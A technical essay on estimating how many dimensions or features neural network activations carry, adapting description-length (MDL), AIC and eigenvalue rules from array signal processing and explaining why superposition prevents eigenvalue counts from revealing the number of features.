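# Counting the dimensions of neural activations with description-length and eigenvalue rules, and what superposition does to the count

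## What is being counted: eigenvalues, dimensions and features

Source enumeration is the signal-processing problem of working out how many separate emitters produced the readings of several sensors. In an array of radio antennas or underwater microphones, each sensor receives a different mixture of all the emitters' signals. Since the 1980s engineers have had rules that estimate the number of emitters from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, a table of how the sensor readings vary together.

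A layer of a neural network poses a similar-looking problem. For each input, the layer outputs a list of numbers. Many properties of the input contribute to each number, and nobody knows in advance how many properties there are. The array rules run on such data without modification, but it is harder to tell whether the result has anything to do with the properties, partly because "dimensionality" has several meanings.

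### Variance along directions

A layer of width p outputs p numbers for each input, and these numbers form the input's activation vector. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) examines a Llama 3 language model in which p is 4,096. Each activation vector is a point in p-dimensional space, so N inputs give a cloud of N points. The p × p covariance matrix describes the shape of that cloud. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of coordinates.

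Suppose p = 2, both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. The cloud is a thin ellipse along the diagonal line where the two coordinates are equal. The variance along that line is 1.9 and the variance across it is 0.1. These two numbers are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the two perpendicular directions are its eigenvectors. For any p, there are p perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of these directions, and the eigenvalues add up to the total variance. The list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest is called the spectrum.

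### One model for arrays and layers

Wax and Kailath (1983), in *Determining the Number of Signals by Information Theoretic Criteria*, write the readings of an array as a weighted sum of q signals plus noise:

x = Wf + n

The vector x contains the p readings, f contains the strengths of the q sources at a given moment, and each column of W is the direction in which one source changes the readings. The noise n has the same variance σ² at every sensor and is uncorrelated across sensors.

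*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses the same equation for a layer. The sources become features, which are properties of the input such as "is written in French", and each column of W becomes a direction in activation space. The noise term is whatever the features don't explain. Physics justifies the equation for an array, but for a network it is a hypothesis, though one with a good deal of evidence behind it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a feature may be a very nonlinear function of the input, since only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

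If the noise is uncorrelated with the sources, the covariance matrix of x is

WSWᵀ + σ²I

where S is the covariance matrix of the source strengths and I is the identity matrix. Wax and Kailath add two conditions. The columns of W must be linearly independent, and no source may be a fixed combination of the others. The signal part WSWᵀ then has rank q, which means that q of its eigenvalues are positive and the other p − q are zero. Adding σ²I raises every eigenvalue by σ². So the p − q smallest eigenvalues all equal σ², the rest are larger, and anyone who had the exact covariance matrix could read off q by counting the ones above the floor. Five sensors, noise of variance 1 and a single source that adds variance 3 along its direction give the spectrum 4, 1, 1, 1, 1.

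"Superposition" has different meanings in signal processing and neural network research. In *Sample Eigenvalue Based Detection of High-Dimensional Signals in White Noise*, Nadakuditi and Edelman (2008) call the observation a "superposition" of signals, meaning their sum. Neural network researchers use the word only for a sum with more features than dimensions. Signals from two radio sources received by seven antennas are a superposition only in the older sense, because there are fewer sources than antennas.

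### Three meanings of "dimensionality"

"Number of dimensions" can mean the rank of the signal part, an integer that never exceeds p. It can also mean an effective dimensionality, a single number, usually not whole, that summarises how many directions carry the variance. People sometimes use it for the number of features, q, which is the number of columns of W. The equation allows q to exceed p.

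People use effective dimensionality because rank counts every nonzero eigenvalue, however small. If a covariance matrix has D equal positive eigenvalues and the rest are zero, making one of the zeros slightly positive raises the rank to D + 1. In real data, a little noise is enough to make every eigenvalue positive, and the rank then just equals the width of the layer. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, a 2025 tutorial for neuroscientists, describes the typical situation: a channel between two groups of neurons is formally ten-dimensional, but most of what passes through it lies along about two directions.

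The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

(λ₁ + … + λₚ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₚ²)

It equals D when there are D equal eigenvalues, and adding one tiny eigenvalue hardly changes it. Chun and colleagues describe it as a softer count than the rank.

In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli (2007) instead use entropy, the standard measure of how evenly shares are spread. They divide each eigenvalue by the total to get shares s that sum to 1, compute the entropy −Σ s log s with natural logarithms, and take its exponential. This also gives D for D equal eigenvalues. Their example is a pair of strongly correlated variables, whose covariance matrix has rank 2 but an effective rank just above 1. For the ellipse with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, the effective rank is 1.22 and the participation ratio is 1.10.

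Two cruder counts are also common. A variance-threshold count is the smallest number of leading eigenvalues that together make up a chosen share of the total, often 90%. An eigenvalue-gap rule counts the eigenvalues before the largest drop in the spectrum. For the spectrum 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, the measures give the following values:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | non-zero eigenvalues | 5 |
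| Participation ratio | 8² / (16 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 64/20 | 3.2 |
| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of ½, ⅛, ⅛, ⅛, ⅛ | 4 |
| Count at 90% of variance | four eigenvalues hold 87.5%, five hold 100% | 5 |
| Largest gap | the only drop comes after the first eigenvalue | 1 |

These counts are all valid, but they measure different things. The gap rule counts the directions that stand out from the rest. The threshold count suits someone who wants to compress the data and can accept losing a tenth of the variance. It depends on the threshold (at 85% it would be 4), and Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, classes such cut-offs among rules of thumb that are often arbitrary. The participation ratio and the effective rank use different measures of how evenly the variance is spread across directions, and each gives the number of equally strong directions that would score the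 same as the actual spectrum.

Those two definitions can differ a lot. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, which gives the large ones extra weight, so it is never above the effective rank. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how similar language models' outputs are, notes that the two can diverge when the spectrum has a heavy tail of small eigenvalues. For a single correlation matrix of 30 personality scores from 617,180 people in the United States, Del Giudice reports an effective rank of 17.47 and a participation ratio of 10.78.

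The effective rank also depends on which matrix it is computed from. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) uses the mean-centred activations themselves. Roy and Vetterli's general formula takes singular values, and those of the activation matrix are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. For the spectrum in the table, the formula would then give 4.76 instead of 4. Reported effective dimensionalities are therefore hard to compare unless both the formula and the matrix are given.

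Using a small sample of neurons or inputs also lowers the measured participation ratio. Under some simplifying assumptions, Chun and colleagues show that its reciprocal is roughly 1/(number of neurons) + 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(true value). With a true value of 50, 100 recorded neurons and 200 inputs, the expected measurement is about 29. In an artificial network one can record every neuron, so the number of inputs is usually the main limit. Chun and colleagues' Llama 3 test, for example, used at most 483 sentences per language for 4,096 coordinates.

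For counting sources, though, the main defect of effective dimensionality is that it does not separate signal from noise, as Del Giudice stresses, and even unlimited data would not fix this. Switching off the source in the five-sensor example makes the spectrum 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, so both measures equal 5 even though there are no sources. Switching it on lowers them to 3.2 and 4.

### More features than dimensions

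Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A p-dimensional space has at most p mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the feature directions must overlap. When one feature is active, a readout along an overlapping direction picks up part of it, as if the other feature were weakly active. This is called interference.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, which stores two features in a single number. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the layer outputs the first minus the second. An output of 1 means the first feature is on, −1 means the second is on, and 0 means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel and the output is again 0. If the features are independent and each is on for 1% of inputs, this happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the readout recovers about 99% of each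 feature's variance. If each were on half the time, it would happen on a quarter of inputs, and the readout would recover none of the variance.

Sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs, makes superposition practical because interference between overlapping features does harm only when they are active together. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the terminology, points out that width also helps because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a wide layer can hold very many features that each disturb the others only slightly.

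The readout in the two-feature example has to be nonlinear. It keeps positive outputs for one feature and negative outputs for the other, whereas the best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature, however sparse they are. The number of features in a layer therefore depends partly on which readouts one allows and how much error one tolerates. A count of features is also less well defined than a count of radio transmitters, because Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a satisfactory definition of a feature.

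Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, in which single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but polysemanticity can occur without superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45° to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, even though the directions don't overlap and there are enough dimensions for both. This doesn't affect eigenvalue methods, because rotating a cloud of points leaves its eigenvalues unchanged.

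With superposition, the eigenvalues do not determine the number of features. The two-feature example has one output and therefore one eigenvalue, so no rule that counts eigenvalues can return 2. The spectrum 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 is a less extreme case. It fits one source in noise, five noise-free, uncorrelated features along separate axes with variances 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, or eight noise-free, uncorrelated features of variance 1. If the axes are e₁ to e₅, the eight features lie along the unit-length directions (e₁ + eⱼ)/√2 and (e₁ − eⱼ)/√2 for j = 2, 3, 4, 5. Each feature adds ½ to the variance along e₁, for a total of 4. Each of the other axes receives ½ from two features, for a total of 1, and the cross terms cancel.

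The three covariance matrices are identical, so their eigenvectors can't distinguish the cases either. Telling one source from five features or eight requires information from outside the covariance matrix. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) makes the corresponding point about effective rank and participation ratio, which count significant dimensions but don't directly measure how many features share each neuron.

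### Description length

The gap rule requires someone to judge which drop is large enough to count. Minimum description length (MDL) replaces that judgement with a comparison of code lengths. Grünwald introduces the idea in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third looks irregular but has about four times as many 0s as 1s.

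A sender can use that imbalance to shorten the message. The sender first transmits the number of 1s, an extra parameter that takes 14 bits, and then uses a code suited to a sequence with 20% 1s, which needs about 0.72 bits per symbol. The total is roughly 7,230 bits instead of 10,000. For the coin tosses, sending the extra 14 bits shortens the rest of the message by less than one bit on average, so it takes fewer bits to send the tosses as they are.

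*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states the general principle that the preferred model is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then the data given the model. Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A polynomial of higher degree leaves smaller errors to encode but has more coefficients, and past some degree the extra coefficients take more bits than the smaller errors save.

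In source enumeration, the number of directions k takes the place of the degree. Each additional direction takes bits to specify, so it shortens the total description only if the data vary along it more than noise of equal variance in every direction would explain. Wax and Kailath expressed this trade-off as a formula that requires only the eigenvalues, N and p.

The principle has two limits. The length of the model part depends on the code chosen for models, which Grünwald treats as a real difficulty for the simple two-part version. More important here, the principle selects the shortest description only from the candidates it is given. Wax and Kailath's candidates all have the form "k directions plus equal noise", with k smaller than p. Given the exact spectrum 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a large N, their rule returns 1 whether the data came from one source, five features or eight features.

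In the model above, the number of directions that stand out from the noise equals the number of features if there are fewer features than dimensions, the feature directions are linearly independent, no feature is a fixed combination of others, the noise has equal variance in every direction, and there are enough samples to distinguish these directions from the noise. The designer of a sensor array can meet some of these conditions by installing more sensors than the likely number of emitters. But nobody chooses how many features a trained layer will represent, and a layer in superposition violates the first condition by definition.

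## Two sources and seven sensors: deriving the description-length rule

Counting the eigenvalues above σ² gives q only if the covariance matrix is known exactly. An engineer has to estimate the matrix from N samples, and estimation error makes all the eigenvalues different, including those that would be equal with unlimited data. Chen, Wicks and Adve (2001), in *Development of a statistical procedure for detecting the number of signals*, simulated seven sensors receiving two sources and took 100 samples. The eigenvalues were 10.36, 7.37, 1.20, 1.07, 0.96, 0.71 and 0.58, although the last five have the same true value. The gap after the second eigenvalue is obvious here, but it shrinks when the sources are weaker, and someone then has to decide how much of the spread among the small eigenvalues is due to chance.

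Before the 1980s, engineers usually estimated the number of sources with a series of significance tests that Bartlett and Lawley developed in the 1950s. The engineer first tests whether all p eigenvalues could be equal. If the test rejects this, the engineer tests the smallest p − 1, then the smallest p − 2, and stops at the first group that could be equal. Each test compares a statistic with a threshold. The procedure misses weak sources if the threshold is too strict and detects sources in pure noise if it is too lenient. Wax and Kailath objected that choosing the threshold requires subjective judgement.

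Wax and Kailath proposed scoring a set of candidate models and taking the k with the lowest score as the estimate of q. Each model has k sources plus equal noise, with k from 0 to p − 1. They published the method in a 1983 report and then in a journal version, *Detection of signals by information theoretic criteria* (1985).

### What the method assumes

Stated exactly, Wax and Kailath's two conditions on the model x = Wf + n are:

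1. The source covariance matrix S is nonsingular.
2. The matrix W has full column rank, so the q direction vectors are linearly independent.

An echo violates the first assumption if it is an exact scaled copy of the original signal, because the two then rise and fall together and the array in effect receives one source. The second assumption fails whenever one direction vector is a linear combination of the others, which always happens when q exceeds p.

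These conditions leave exactly p − q eigenvalues at the noise floor σ². Along a unit vector v, the sources contribute variance vᵀWSWᵀv. This is zero if v is perpendicular to every column of W, and there are p − q independent directions like this because W has q independent columns. If v lies in the span of the columns, Wᵀv is nonzero, so the sources add positive variance because S is nonsingular. Estimating the number of sources is therefore equivalent to estimating how many times the smallest eigenvalue repeats, as Chiani (2014) notes in *Model Order Selection*.

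### Measuring the fit

To score model k, Wax and Kailath first find the version of it that makes the observed data most probable. They assume that the samples are independent and Gaussian. Radio and sonar data are usually complex numbers, which record the phase of a wave as well as its amplitude. For such data the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant,

−N [ln det R + tr(R⁻¹R̂)]

where R is the covariance matrix under model k and R̂ is the one measured from the samples. The determinant, det, is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues, and the trace, tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries.

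The measured eigenvalues are l₁ to lₚ, from largest to smallest. The best-fitting R keeps the k largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors exactly as measured. Its remaining p − k eigenvalues must all be equal, and the best value for them is the arithmetic mean of the measured ones, a.

Substituting these estimates simplifies the formula a good deal. In the trace term, each of the first k directions contributes lᵢ/lᵢ = 1. The others contribute their sum divided by a, which is p − k. The total is p for every k, so, as Marvasti, Amini and colleagues (2009) point out in *A Unified Approach to Sparse Signal Processing*, the term drops out of the comparison. What remains is the determinant, and the negative log-likelihood becomes

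N [ln l₁ + … + ln lₖ + (p − k) ln a]

Subtracting N times the sum of the logarithms of all p eigenvalues changes every model's score by the same amount. It leaves

N(p − k) ln(a/g)

where g is the geometric mean of the p − k trailing eigenvalues, meaning the (p − k)th root of their product.

The arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never below their geometric mean, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are equal. The expression is therefore a misfit score that is zero if the trailing eigenvalues are equal, as model k requires, and grows as they spread out. It depends only on the ratio of a to g, so increasing the gain on every sensor by the same factor doesn't change it.

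This is also a likelihood-ratio statistic of the kind that Bartlett and Lawley compared with their thresholds, so the penalty is the new part of the method. The method needs a penalty because the misfit can only fall as k increases. At k = p − 1, only one trailing eigenvalue is left, so a equals g and the misfit is zero for any data.

### Charging for parameters

In description-length terms, the negative log-likelihood is the length of the code for the data once the receiver knows the model. The parameters must be encoded too, and each adds ½ ln N to the length, because N samples determine a typical parameter only to within an error proportional to 1/√N. That leaves roughly √N distinguishable values, and specifying one of them takes ln √N, or ½ ln N. (Natural logarithms give lengths in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) Rissanen derived this term from coding. Schwarz started from the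 posterior probability of each model and arrived at the same formula for large samples, so statisticians call it the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC.

Model k has k signal eigenvalues, one noise variance and k signal eigenvectors. The eigenvalues and the variance are k + 1 real parameters. A complex eigenvector with p entries contains 2p real numbers, but fixing its length and arbitrary overall phase removes two. It must also be perpendicular to every earlier eigenvector, which removes two more for each, so the i-th eigenvector has 2(p − i) free parameters. The noise eigenvectors add no parameters because the noise is equal in all directions of its subspace, so any perpendicular set of directions describes it equally well. The total is k(2p − k) + 1. The 1 is the same for every model, so it can be dropped.

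The two scores for complex data are then

MDL(k) = N(p − k) ln(a/g) + ½ k(2p − k) ln N

AIC(k) = 2N(p − k) ln(a/g) + 2k(2p − k)

Akaike's criterion (AIC) instead estimates how far the fitted distribution is, on average, from the true one. Its penalty corrects for how much better a model looks on the data it was fitted to. When AIC is halved to put it on the same scale as MDL, the two differ only in the penalty per parameter, which is 1 under AIC and ½ ln N under MDL. MDL is stricter when there are eight or more samples, which is practically always, as Liavas and Regalia (2001) remark in *On the Behavior of Information Theoretic Criteria for Model Order Selection*. Its penalty is 2.3 nats per parameter at N = 100 and 6.9 at a million samples.

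### The version for real-valued activations

Activations are real numbers, so both parts of the score change. The log-likelihood of real Gaussian data has a factor of N/2 in place of N. A real eigenvector has p entries and no phase, and loses one degree of freedom to its fixed length and one to each earlier eigenvector, which leaves p − i for the i-th. Adding the k eigenvalues gives k(2p − k + 1)/2 parameters, again without the noise variance that every model shares. At ½ ln N each, the rule for activations is

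MDL(k) = (N/2)(p − k) ln(a/g) + ¼ k(2p − k + 1) ln N, for k = 0, 1, …, p − 1

and the corresponding AIC is N(p − k) ln(a/g) + k(2p − k + 1). *Limiting laws and consistent estimation criteria for fixed and diverging number* (2020) gives the same penalties for real data. Activations usually have a nonzero mean, unlike the signals in the array model. Estimating the mean adds p parameters to every model, so the comparison is unaffected as long as R̂ comes from centred data.

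It is easy to apply the complex formula to real data by mistake. Doubling the real MDL score gives the complex one plus ½ k ln N, so the complex formula penalizes each direction slightly too little. For a single direction, the penalty is too small by one part in 2p, which matters for four sensors but is negligible for a layer 4,096 wide.

Suppose a layer has p = 4, and N = 100 inputs give the eigenvalues 6, 3, 1.1 and 0.9. The scores are:

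| k | Trailing eigenvalues | a | g | Misfit | Parameters | Penalty | MDL | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 3, 1.1, 0.9 | 2.75 | 2.05 | 58.3 | 0 | 0 | 58.3 | 116.6 |
| 1 | 3, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.67 | 1.44 | 22.2 | 4 | 9.2 | 31.4 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 1.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 7 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 9 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 18.0 |

Both rules give a count of 2. Going from one direction to two adds 6.9 nats to the penalty and removes 21.7 nats of misfit. A third direction would add another 4.6 nats to the penalty and remove at most the remaining 0.5 nats of misfit.

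The example also shows how far apart the last two eigenvalues would have to be before a rule counted a third direction. If their mean stays at 1, AIC switches to k = 3 when they reach about 1.2 and 0.8, and MDL switches at about 1.3 and 0.7. So the method still has thresholds, but N and p determine them, unlike in the older tests.

*Statistical Performance Analysis of MDL Source Enumeration in Array Processing* (Haddadi, Malek Mohammadi and colleagues, 2009) gives the explicit threshold for choosing between no source and one. The choice depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the mean of the others. With four real-valued sensors, MDL detects a source if this ratio exceeds about 1.95 for 100 samples, or 1.3 for 1,000 samples.

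The penalties are large in wide layers. The first direction in a layer of width 4,096 takes 4,096 parameters, so its penalty with 100,000 inputs is about 23,600 nats. The direction is worth including only if it shortens the code for each input by at least about 0.24 nats on average.

### Why AIC counts too many

An estimator of q is consistent if the probability that it returns the true value approaches 1 as N grows. Wax and Kailath argue that MDL is consistent and that AIC is not, and the four-dimensional example shows why.

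Suppose the true eigenvalues are 6, 3, 1 and 1, so that q = 2. Stopping at k = 1 leaves the eigenvalue 3 among the supposed noise, so a stays above g however many samples there are. The extra misfit grows in proportion to N, at about 0.22 nats per sample. Using fewer parameters lowers the penalty by only 3 nats under AIC and 1.5 ln N nats under MDL. The misfit soon outgrows both reductions, so with enough data neither rule counts too few dimensions.

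The misfit that a superfluous direction removes, by contrast, does not grow with N in this way. The two noise eigenvalues have the same true value, but their sample values differ by chance, and a model with k = 3 fits that difference. In large samples, the probability that this removes more than t nats of misfit is e⁻ᵗ. The third direction adds two parameters, for which AIC's penalty is 2 nats. AIC therefore counts a third direction with probability e⁻², or 13.5%, and more data do not reduce this. MDL's penalty is ln N, so its probability of overcounting is 1/N, which is 1% at 100 samples and 0.01% at 10,000. In this example, both rules amount to significance tests, AIC with a fixed error rate like the old tests and MDL with one that falls as N grows.

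*On Detection of Number of Signals in Presence of White Noise* (Zhao, Krishnaiah and Bai, 1985) points out that the improvement from superfluous directions does not always follow a standard chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. Wax and Kailath's general proof assumes that it does. The assumption holds in the case above because k = 3 is the largest model and can match any sample covariance matrix exactly. When there are more noise eigenvalues, a model with one superfluous direction uses the largest of them, and the largest of several random values follows a different distribution.

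The conclusion about MDL still holds, because Zhao and colleagues prove it another way. They show that sample eigenvalues converge to within about √(ln ln N / N) of their true values. Extra directions can therefore reduce the misfit by at most order ln ln N, which grows very slowly (ln ln N is 2.6 at a million samples). Any penalty per parameter that grows faster than ln ln N but slower than N eventually gives the right count with probability 1. MDL's penalty of ½ ln N falls in this range, but AIC's constant penalty does not. *Estimation of the number of principal components in high-dimensional multivariate extremes* (2025) describes this contrast as typical for data with a fixed number of dimensions and finds the same pattern in a model of extreme events.

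This proof is also more useful for neural networks than the original one. Activations are not Gaussian, and the activations for neighbouring words of a text are not independent. Zhao and colleagues' theorem covers non-Gaussian data and allows dependence between samples if it fades quickly enough. According to *Robust Multiple Signal Classification via Probability Measure Transformation* (2015), the sample eigenvalues must converge at the rate above, and the p − q smallest true eigenvalues must be equal and separated from the rest. The Gaussian formula then only scores spectra, and it finds the right count for any distribution that meets these conditions. The equal-noise condition cannot be relaxed. *Estimation of the Number of Sources in Unbalanced Arrays* describes MDL as robust to departures from the Gaussian assumption but not from white noise.

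A consistent rule can still be wrong with finite data, and MDL then tends to count too few sources. Haddadi and colleagues put its probability of reporting a nonexistent source at about 0.003 with only three sensors and 30 samples, and this falls quickly as either number grows. They focus instead on missed sources, particularly when a source is weak or two sources are so close together that their direction vectors nearly coincide. *Limiting laws and consistent estimation criteria for fixed and diverging number* also finds that ½ ln N can be too heavy a penalty when signals are weak, and that ln ln N or its square root does better in simulations. Choosing a penalty therefore still takes some judgement, because many penalties give a consistent rule but can produce different counts at a given sample size.

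### Simulated and measured arrays

Wax and Kailath tested the method on a simulated row of seven sensors with N = 100. The first simulation had two sources in nearby directions. The AIC scores were 45.3 for one source, 43.1 for two, 46.6 for three, and between 51.1 and 55.0 for larger counts. The minimum was correctly at two, by a narrow margin. They then added a third source and changed the signal-to-noise ratio. The scores were 282.5 for no sources, 162.4 for one, 46.6 for three, 50.9 for four and 51.9 for five, with the minimum again at the correct count, three.

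Each result comes from a single data set, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it does. The 1983 report also gives scores only for AIC, which it has just shown to be inconsistent. These scores do not match the published formula. At k = 6 the misfit is zero, so AIC must equal 2 × 6 × 8 = 96, but the value for the first simulation is 55.0. Wax and Kailath must have used a different scaling, which they do not describe.

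The simulations by Chen and colleagues are easier to check because they give the eigenvalues. They used the same arrangement of seven sensors and 100 samples. For the two-source eigenvalues at the start of this section, the complex-data formulas give an MDL of 72.5 at k = 2 and 87.6 at k = 3. The AIC scores are 82.6 and 89.2, so both rules correctly select two sources. For three sources, the eigenvalues were 10.64, 8.52, 8.20, 1.50, 1.13, 1.07 and 0.72. MDL correctly selects three, with a score of 89.5 at k = 3 against 98.0 at k = 4. AIC scores 93.0 at k = 3 and 91.8 at k = 4, so it selects four. The eigenvalues drop clearly from 8.20 to 1.50, but the fourth is by chance large enough relative to the other noise eigenvalues that AIC counts it as a source.

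Liavas and Regalia measured how often this happens in a related problem, estimating the effective length of a communication channel. The covariance matrix had 12 large eigenvalues and a cluster of small ones. Across 1,000 simulated data sets of 200 samples each, MDL always returned 12, while AIC returned 13 in about 40% of cases. That rate is not directly comparable to the 13.5% in the four-dimensional example, because the small eigenvalues here were only approximately equal.

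Both rules did badly on measurements from a real airborne radar. Chen and colleagues took 1,408 samples from a 22-channel antenna array while a test transmitter sent ten signals. AIC returned 19 and MDL returned 4. The errors are in the expected directions, but the main problem is that the eigenvalues never level off. After a few large values, they fall gradually from 18.4 to 8.7, and the tenth and eleventh are nearly equal, at 14.2 and 14.1. Chen and colleagues' own procedure, which counts the eigenvalues that exceed the smallest by a certain factor, returned 11. To use it, however, they had to decide beforehand how far a signal should stand above the noise, the kind of decision Wax and Kailath wanted to avoid.

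MDL was still commonly used. *Sample size cognizant detection of signals in white noise* (2007) lists MDL's simplicity and large-sample consistency among the main reasons. The same paper says MDL's most important unresolved defect is that it fails when there are fewer samples than sensors. Some sample eigenvalues are then exactly zero, which makes g zero and the misfit infinite.

### The largest possible answer

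The largest candidate is k = p − 1, so seven sensors cannot yield a count above six. Chen and colleagues note that the standard formulation excludes even q = p because it is unrealistic for an array.

Adding candidate models with p or more sources would not help, because the model with p − 1 sources can already reproduce any sample covariance matrix perfectly. It takes the smallest eigenvalue as the noise variance and treats everything above it as signal. A real p × p covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries, and model p − 1 has exactly that many parameters, including the noise variance. For p = 4, both numbers are 10. A larger model could not fit better, and any additional parameters would only raise its score. If ten sources reach seven sensors, the rule returns at most six, however many samples are collected.

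## Large arrays with noisy spectra: when the noise eigenvalues are unequal

MDL identifies noise as a group of equal eigenvalues at the bottom of the spectrum. A finite sample spreads these eigenvalues out even if their true values are equal, as the seven-sensor example showed. The true values may also differ, because some sensors are noisier than others or because sensors share noise. MDL misses real sources when a large array has few samples, and it counts sources that don't exist when the true noise eigenvalues are unequal. More data make the overcounting worse.

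### How far sampling spreads the noise

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the sample eigenvalues of pure noise when p and N are both large. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the sample eigenvalues fill the range between two edges:

x₋ = σ²(1 − √(p/N))² and x₊ = σ²(1 + √(p/N))²

Their average is still σ², and their standard deviation is σ²√(p/N). For N ≥ p, the density at a point x between the edges is

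√((x − x₋)(x₊ − x)) / (2πσ²x · p/N)

With p = 1,000 sensors and N = 4,000 samples, the square root of p/N is 0.5, so the edges are 0.25σ² and 2.25σ². The largest noise eigenvalue is nine times the smallest, although all 1,000 have the same true value. When there are fewer samples than sensors, p − N eigenvalues are exactly zero and the rest lie between the edges.

The law is exact only in the limit, but it also works for small arrays. Everson and Roberts (1999), in *Inferring the eigenvalues of covariance matrices from limited, noisy data*, found fairly good agreement with ten dimensions and 100 samples. They also note that the noise need not be Gaussian, as long as its entries are independent and identically distributed. For the previous section's seven sensors and 100 samples, the edges are 0.54σ² and 1.60σ², and the five noise eigenvalues ran from 0.58 to 1.20.

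### The weakest detectable signal

A weak signal can disappear inside this spread. Suppose that one true eigenvalue is λ, above σ², and the rest equal σ². Nadakuditi and Edelman use a result from random matrix theory that gives the position of the corresponding sample eigenvalue when p and N are large:

- If λ is above σ²(1 + √(p/N)), the sample eigenvalue is close to λ(1 + σ²(p/N)/(λ − σ²)), which lies beyond the upper edge of the noise.
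- If λ is at or below that threshold, the sample eigenvalue sits at the upper edge, where the largest noise eigenvalue would be anyway.

With p = 1,000 and N = 4,000, the threshold is 1.5σ². A true eigenvalue of 3σ² appears at about 3.4σ², above the edge of the bulk at 2.25σ², while one of 1.4σ² does not separate from the bulk. For a layer of width 4,096 and a million inputs, the threshold is only 1.064σ². Wang, Wu and Fan prove in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (2024) that layers with random weights have a similar threshold, below which signals in the input merge into the bulk of the spectrum.

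Nadakuditi and Edelman call the number of true eigenvalues above the threshold the effective number of identifiable signals. In the large-p limit, no rule that uses only the sample eigenvalues can reliably find more signals than this, though a method that also uses information about the signal directions might.

They conclude that adding sensors can only make detection harder, because it raises the threshold. That is right if the signal's eigenvalue stays the same. But if every added sensor receives the source equally well, the variance the source contributes grows in proportion to p, while the excess over σ² needed for detection grows only as √p. By their own formula, the larger array can then detect weaker sources.

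MDL needs a much stronger signal than this limit. Let r be the ratio of a sample eigenvalue to the mean of the eigenvalues below it. In a large array of real-valued sensors, counting that eigenvalue as a signal reduces the misfit by about (N/2)(r − 1 − ln r) nats and adds about ½p ln N to the penalty. MDL therefore counts the first signals only if

r − 1 − ln r > (p/N) ln N

For complex data, both sides of the condition double, so it is unchanged. With p = 1,000 and N = 4,000, MDL needs a sample eigenvalue of about 4.6σ², which corresponds to a true eigenvalue of about 4.3σ², although the detection limit in principle is 1.5σ². With p = 4,096 and a million samples, MDL needs a true eigenvalue of about 1.36σ², compared with a limit of 1.064σ².

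Everson and Roberts give an example between the two limits. They mixed two fragments of music into 20 channels, added noise of variance 1 and took 200 samples. The weaker component had a true eigenvalue of 1.54, above the detection threshold of 1.32, but MDL gave a count of only 1. A Bayesian rule by Rajan and Rayner gave 13. Everson and Roberts' own Bayesian method first gave 7, and a modified version gave 1. They got the correct answer, 2, only after estimating the noise variance by fitting the lower part of the spectrum to the Marchenko–Pastur law. They chose an extremely hard example, but it shows how much a count near the threshold can depend on the estimate of σ².

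### An estimator for large arrays

Nadakuditi and Edelman require the trailing eigenvalues to spread as those of pure noise would, instead of requiring them to be equal. For each candidate k, they divide the mean square of the p − k trailing eigenvalues by the square of their mean. This ratio equals p − k divided by the eigenvalues' participation ratio. It would be 1 if the eigenvalues were all equal, but for pure noise it is close to 1 + p/N. With p = 1,000 and N = 4,000, pure noise gives about 1.25, which corresponds to a participation ratio of about 800 instead of 1,000.

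For real data, the deviation from the expected value is

tₖ = p[ratio − (1 + p/N)] − p/N

where the last term corrects a small bias. The estimate is the k, smaller than both p and N, that minimizes

¼(N/p)² tₖ² + 2(k + 1)

The first term measures how improbable the observed spread would be for pure noise. The second is the AIC penalty for only k + 1 parameters, the k signal eigenvalues and the noise variance. The rule does not model the eigenvectors, so it avoids the roughly p parameters per direction that make MDL strict. It also works with fewer samples than sensors. The derivation assumes far fewer signals than sensors.

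Nadakuditi and Edelman compared this rule with MDL on simulated complex data. The two largest true eigenvalues were 10 and 3, and the rest were 1. When N was below p, they used a common modification of MDL that keeps only the nonzero eigenvalues. The table gives the share of 4,000 trials in which each rule returned the effective number of signals.

| Samples | Threshold | Effective number | New rule, p = 32 | New rule, p = 512 | MDL, p = 32 | MDL, p = 512 |
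|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 4p | 1.5 | 2 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 30.8% | 0% |
| N = p | 2 | 2 | 59.7% | 76.8% | 0.05% | 0% |
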